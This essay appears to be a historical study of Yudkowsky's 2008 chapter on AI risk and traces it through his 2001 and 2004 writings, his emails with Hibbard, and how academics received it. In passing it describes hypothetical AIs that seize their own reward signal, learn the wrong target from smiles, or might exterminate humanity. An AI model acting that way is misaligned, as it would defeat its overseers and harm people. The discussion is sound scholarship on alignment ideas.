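When a person is punched, their adrenaline rises and their hands form fists before they have time to think. Yudkowsky imagined a young AI that only notices a fist hitting its nose and decides not to stand there next time. A more experienced AI would realize that the attacker meant to hurt it and that the fist would follow if the AI moved. It might ask the attacker to stop wanting to punch it. It would have no urge to hit back, because hurting a human would not in itself serve any of its goals.

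An AI could work out that people punch less often when they expect to be punched back. It might then retaliate when that served its goals, but people kept telling Yudkowsky that it would also give itself an instinct for retaliation, because instincts are faster. He replied that humans need instincts because neurons are slow, at about 200 signals a second. A processor running at two billion steps a second could repeat the whole chain of reasoning almost instantly. An instinct might save the AI a millisecond, but it would also make the AI retaliate when doing so would work against its current goals, so by those goals the change would do more harm than good.

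Yudkowsky explained human selfishness as a product of natural selection, which works mainly on individuals and so shaped human goals around the self. A designed mind need not have a self at the centre of its goals, and such a mind would have no selfishness to suppress. He thought this was perhaps the most fundamental difference between a human and a Friendly AI.

On this account, resentment and rebellion also evolved, because they helped our ancestors in tribes where status decided who got food and mates. Yudkowsky guaranteed that an AI would not make a speech about humans having had their time, though he granted that it might try to exterminate humanity.

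All this assumes that an AI's motives come from its code and its reasoning. In a footnote, Yudkowsky allowed for another source, human literature. He wrote that a fairly stupid AI might find the idea of punching back there, though it might just as easily burst into tears and accuse its attacker of not loving it any more. This fairly describes how a language model can pick up human behaviour, but he left it out of the chapter.

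### From fears of rebellion to hopes of kindness

In 2001, most of the mistakes Yudkowsky criticized were fears. He wrote that Hollywood had "trained us to worry about exactly the wrong things". People who thought of AIs as slaves planned how to restrain them, and people who thought of them as allies or friends worried about betrayal. In the chapter, he is more concerned about misplaced hope. He warns readers against "thinking up reasons why a fully generic optimization process would be friendly", and describes how builders could cause a catastrophe by wrongly believing that their AI will be kind.

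The chapter differs from Yudkowsky's earlier writing in emphasis. In 2001 he had already criticized the popular hope that AIs would treat us well if we treated them well. He agreed that almost any AI, whatever its goals, would have a reason to stay on good terms with people who could help or hurt it, but he argued that this reason would disappear once the AI was powerful enough to do without them. In the chapter he still makes fun of forecasts about marching robot armies.

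Yudkowsky hardly changed his wording on one point. In 2001 he wrote, "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost." In the August 2006 draft, he wrote that if an AI wants to rewrite itself to no longer be Friendly, "Friendliness has already failed, at the point when the AI forms that intention". Both times he meant that builders should not count on controlling an AI against its will.

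In 2001 he drew a more cheerful lesson from this. He told programmers to give up the "adversarial attitude" and aim for a "unity of will" with the AI. A Friendly AI would agree that safeguards were sensible and help build them, since it too would worry about programming errors. In the draft, he compared building an AI that would harm humanity in any situation at all to aiming a shotgun at your own foot and pulling the trigger.

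Yudkowsky's shift is clearest where he discusses misunderstood instructions. In 2001 he was tired of stories in which an AI, like a genie, grants the letter of a wish and ruins its spirit. He argued that a mind can follow the spirit of a wish it forms itself, just as a person who decides to cross the street doesn't worry about misinterpreting this as a decision to pave it over. In the 2008 chapter, he warns against assuming that an AI will know what its makers meant.

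These two claims are compatible, because a mind that follows its own wishes sensibly may still have the wrong wishes. But unlike the chapter, the 2001 pages, read alone, could easily leave someone reassured about literal-minded machines.

### The essay of 2004

By 2004 Yudkowsky was worried mostly about well-meaning builders, and *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) addressed what a Friendly AI should aim for. In one example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would grant his request without helping him. Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should similarly work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were, and act where those wishes agreed.

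Yudkowsky contrasts this with plans to give an AI a few great moral principles. He calls these plans anthropomorphic because the planners imagine how a list of commandments would affect an attentive human student and expect the same effect on a machine. But the student already has hundreds of other drives, which supply the common sense that the list leaves out. If human psychology had 245 such components and programmers copied ten of them perfectly, the AI would ignore the other 235 and might keep people safe by taking away their liberty.

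Yudkowsky had once been too hopeful himself. At sixteen, he writes, he made a huge philosophical blunder about morality and concluded that he only had to create a powerful self-improving process and let it run. He admitted there was a problem when he was twenty, before he published the 2001 design, so this can't explain why he changed his emphasis afterwards. He probably changed it because he had spent the years in between hearing other people's plans. In the 2004 essay he says he will worry about terrorists writing AIs once he has finished worrying about brilliant, well-intentioned researchers with venture capital, who are far more likely to succeed first.

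The essay also contains the chapter's new general term, "optimization process". Yudkowsky warns readers that "Artificial Intelligence" is a misleading name and that "Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate. In his *SIAI CV critique*, Hibbard adopts the abbreviation RPOP and asks how such a process could stop other people from building superintelligent minds if it decided not to build any itself. Yudkowsky had come close to the idea in 2001, when he described evolution as a way of designing and testing things without any intelligence. In the chapter, he dropped "really powerful" and used the term for anything that reliably hits small targets, including natural selection.

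### What survived and what went

Several of the chapter's examples have ancestors in the two earlier texts:

| Point | Earlier version | Version in the chapter |
|---|---|---|
| A policy combines a value with a factual belief | A planet whose people fight over which side of the road to drive on (2001) | An AI programmed to bring about communism |
| An AI judges changes to its goals by its present goals | The instinct for retaliation (2001) | The pill that makes you enjoy murder |
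| An AI can do harm without malice | A traffic controller that runs over pedestrians (2001) | An AI that neither hates nor loves you |
| Films give machines human feelings | A list of film clichés (2001) | Agent Smith's look of disgust |
| A system can learn the wrong target from smiles | A solar system covered in tiny smiley faces (2004) | A galaxy covered in them, with a quotation from Hibbard |
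| A plan can work as intended and still help nobody | Plans that "would fail even if they succeeded" (2004) | Philosophical failure |

In a footnote to his 2001 writing on Friendly AI, Yudkowsky describes a traffic controller to which it has never occurred that running people over is bad, as opposed to a fanatic that thinks traffic matters more than people. So the idea of indifference appeared seven years before the book. The 2001 text also uses a 200-foot-tall cheesecake as an example of an odd goal that an AI might have. The chapter uses cheesecakes for a different purpose.

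The driving example is arguably better than the one that replaced it. The planet's two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, both want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side of the road is safer. A good traffic AI would find out which side is safer and direct the cars there. The newer example is more vivid, but it isolates factual disagreement less well because communists and their opponents also disagree about values.

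The chapter leaves out most of the design in the 2001 text. That text has sections on "wisdom tournaments", "causal validity semantics" and a flight recorder for the AI's hardware, and its 46-page glossary is longer than the whole chapter. Yudkowsky also refers to an AI there as "ve" instead of "it". In the chapter, he makes only one brief technical suggestion, that an AI might prove its changes to its own code correct, and says he will not explore it in detail. His account of Friendly AI in the chapter also leaves out the 2004 proposal.

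He replaced the design with evidence about human beings. In 2001 he had used evolutionary psychology to explain where retaliation and selfishness came from, and so why a machine need not have them. In the chapter he used it to explain why people are alike and expect other minds to be like theirs, and he supported this with published research and the experiment on God and Uncomp. His subject had shifted from the psychology of AIs to the psychology of the people who think about them, which scientists could at least study in 2006.

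The drawback is that Yudkowsky no longer answers the fear of rebellion in detail. Pinker's 2015 complaint that people project a domineering human character onto machines was close to what Yudkowsky had written about tribal politics in 2001. A critic who knew only the chapter would have had to infer from its map of possible minds that Yudkowsky agreed.

### Writing for an academic book

Some of the changes came from the book's requirements. In an email of 6 June 2006, Yudkowsky told Hibbard that the editors had asked him to quote named people who held the views he was arguing against. He found this difficult because he had mostly met these views in conversation and on mailing lists. He thought it unfair to hold an email written in thirty minutes to the standards of a journal article.

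So he went looking for a quotation. He read the online version of Hibbard's book, then searched Hibbard's journal articles for a passage with the same ideas. He told Hibbard that other AI researchers had made similar mistakes, and that he had singled him out because he had published his in a peer-reviewed AI journal. (*Computer Graphics* was, as its name suggests, a publication about computer graphics.)

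The smiley-face example was already in the 2004 essay, where Yudkowsky did not attribute it to anyone. He may have had Hibbard in mind even then, but the order of events suggests that he chose the Hibbard quotation to suit an argument he already had, rather than developing the argument as a reply to Hibbard's paper.

Yudkowsky kept the 2001 passage after Hibbard asked him to use a newer one. In his email of 12 June, Yudkowsky said that nothing in Hibbard's 2004 paper would make as much sense to readers, because no paragraph in it introduced the whole plan. The 2001 passage was easy to quote because it summarized Hibbard's plan clearly, although he no longer held that plan. Yudkowsky would mention the newer plan only in the footnote he had already offered.

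Yudkowsky would have preferred a more rigorous example, AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI weights every computer program that could have produced its observations so far by 2⁻ⁿ, where *n* is the program's length in bits, so shorter programs count more. It then chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run AIXI, but its definition is exact, and Yudkowsky thought Hutter was the only researcher who couldn't escape criticism by promising to use a different algorithm.

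Yudkowsky doesn't say in the email what would go wrong with AIXI. Presumably it would seize control of its own reward signal, since it values nothing else. In the 2004 essay he describes a similar AI that works for a reward button and eventually fills the solar system with ever larger records of its total reward.

Yudkowsky left AIXI out because it would have taken far too much space to introduce, and because in his experience even most AI academics had trouble understanding it. He said he had not had room to discuss *anything* in detail. The argument about retaliation fills nine pages of the 2001 text, while the murder pill gets a single sentence.

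Readers of the book could therefore look up the position, and Hibbard had a chance to answer. But Yudkowsky used one man's abandoned plan to represent a mistake he thought was general, and a single quotation can't show how common a mistake is. The best version of Yudkowsky's argument, about the difference between telling things apart and sorting them, is in the emails. He approved of moving the dispute to separate web pages, but anyone who reads only the chapter misses his clearest answer to the obvious objection.

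### The disavowed design

In an email on 6 June, Yudkowsky wrote that he would not like it if someone quoted his own early work, *Creating Friendly AI*, as an example of what not to do, but that it was a legitimate example. He would ask only that the writer make clear that Yudkowsky no longer held its ideas, and he would be offended if anyone presented them as his current approach. Hibbard was asking for similar treatment, and he got roughly that in the footnote.

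On 12 June Hibbard remarked that Yudkowsky had surely not repudiated everything in the 2001 text. Yudkowsky replied that he couldn't think offhand of any positive proposal in it that he would still call correct, except possibly a section where he had worked out the value of information for himself, which was already standard mathematics. He said that some of his criticisms of other people's methods still held, because it is much easier to say what is wrong than what is right.

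Yudkowsky had started to distance himself from his earlier writing before the 2008 chapter. In 2004 he wrote that his younger self had not got the theory right, "not even close". The 2004 essay went out of date even faster than that writing had. He predicted that it would stay current until he had an unexpected insight in late June, then added a note that the insight had taken two days.

This helps to explain why the chapter discusses errors much more than solutions. Space was short, and Yudkowsky no longer had a design he was willing to defend. The arguments he carried over from 2001 are nearly all negative, and they don't depend on the abandoned design. For example, a reader can accept that an AI need not resent its makers without accepting any account of how to make it kind.

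### Longer versions on a blog

In 2008 Yudkowsky returned to much of the chapter's material on a blog, where he had as much space as he wanted. *Mind Projection Fallacy*, from March, opens with the alien and the woman in the torn dress, in nearly the same words. *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, from June, includes the petunia and the molecular machine that animals share with plants and bacteria. *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* repeats the genetic argument with different numbers. If a trait needs six genes and each gene is present in one animal in ten, only one animal in a million has all six. *Magical Categories*, from August, reuses Hibbard's paragraph and the tanks.

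*Ghosts in the Machine*, also from 2008, expands on the remark that the code is the AI. At the end, Yudkowsky considers an AI that nobody has constrained, which does nothing because nobody has "constrained it to understand freedom". People were still linking to the essay in posts about AI safety in June 2025.

These essays, published less formally on a blog, restored some of what the chapter had left out. Someone writing for a journal could cite the short version of the argument in an Oxford book, but the steps that might have convinced a doubtful reader were in the blog posts.

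### How academic readers received it

Yudkowsky (2007) put the draft chapter on his website under a licence that let anyone copy and distribute it unaltered. His institute's site has a Korean translation of the August 2006 version.

Russell and Norvig also cited the chapter in the 2010 edition of their standard AI textbook. Yudkowsky had credited the previous edition (2003) in a footnote. They report his view that designers should build in friendliness from the start while recognizing that their designs may be flawed and that the machine will change as it learns. They then describe the challenge as designing checks and balances for AI systems as they evolve.

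This was a respectful summary in a book that many students read, though "checks and balances" sounds milder than the original. Yudkowsky's draft says that additional defences are safe only if the AI doesn't want to hurt people in the first place.

Hanson was less persuaded. He had liked the chapter on AI less than its companion, and in late 2008 he argued with Yudkowsky on the blog about how suddenly an AI might become powerful. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collected the exchange as a book, but Yudkowsky's own institute published it, so this part of the discussion stayed largely outside academic publishing.

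Loosemore discussed the chapter at a 2014 symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He quotes the published smiley-face passage and a 2011 version in which Yudkowsky gives the network a million training examples. He complains that such frightening scenarios began in an academic context and gained "an aura of respectability" through repetition, even though they rest on a few questionable concepts whose proponents cite only one another.

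The critic is right that repetition is not evidence, and the story of the tanks shows how widely an unsupported claim can spread. But his complaint also shows that the academic version had partly served its purpose. Yudkowsky had said in 2006 that there were no major works on the subject to cite, and eight years later people were citing his work often enough for the critic to object.
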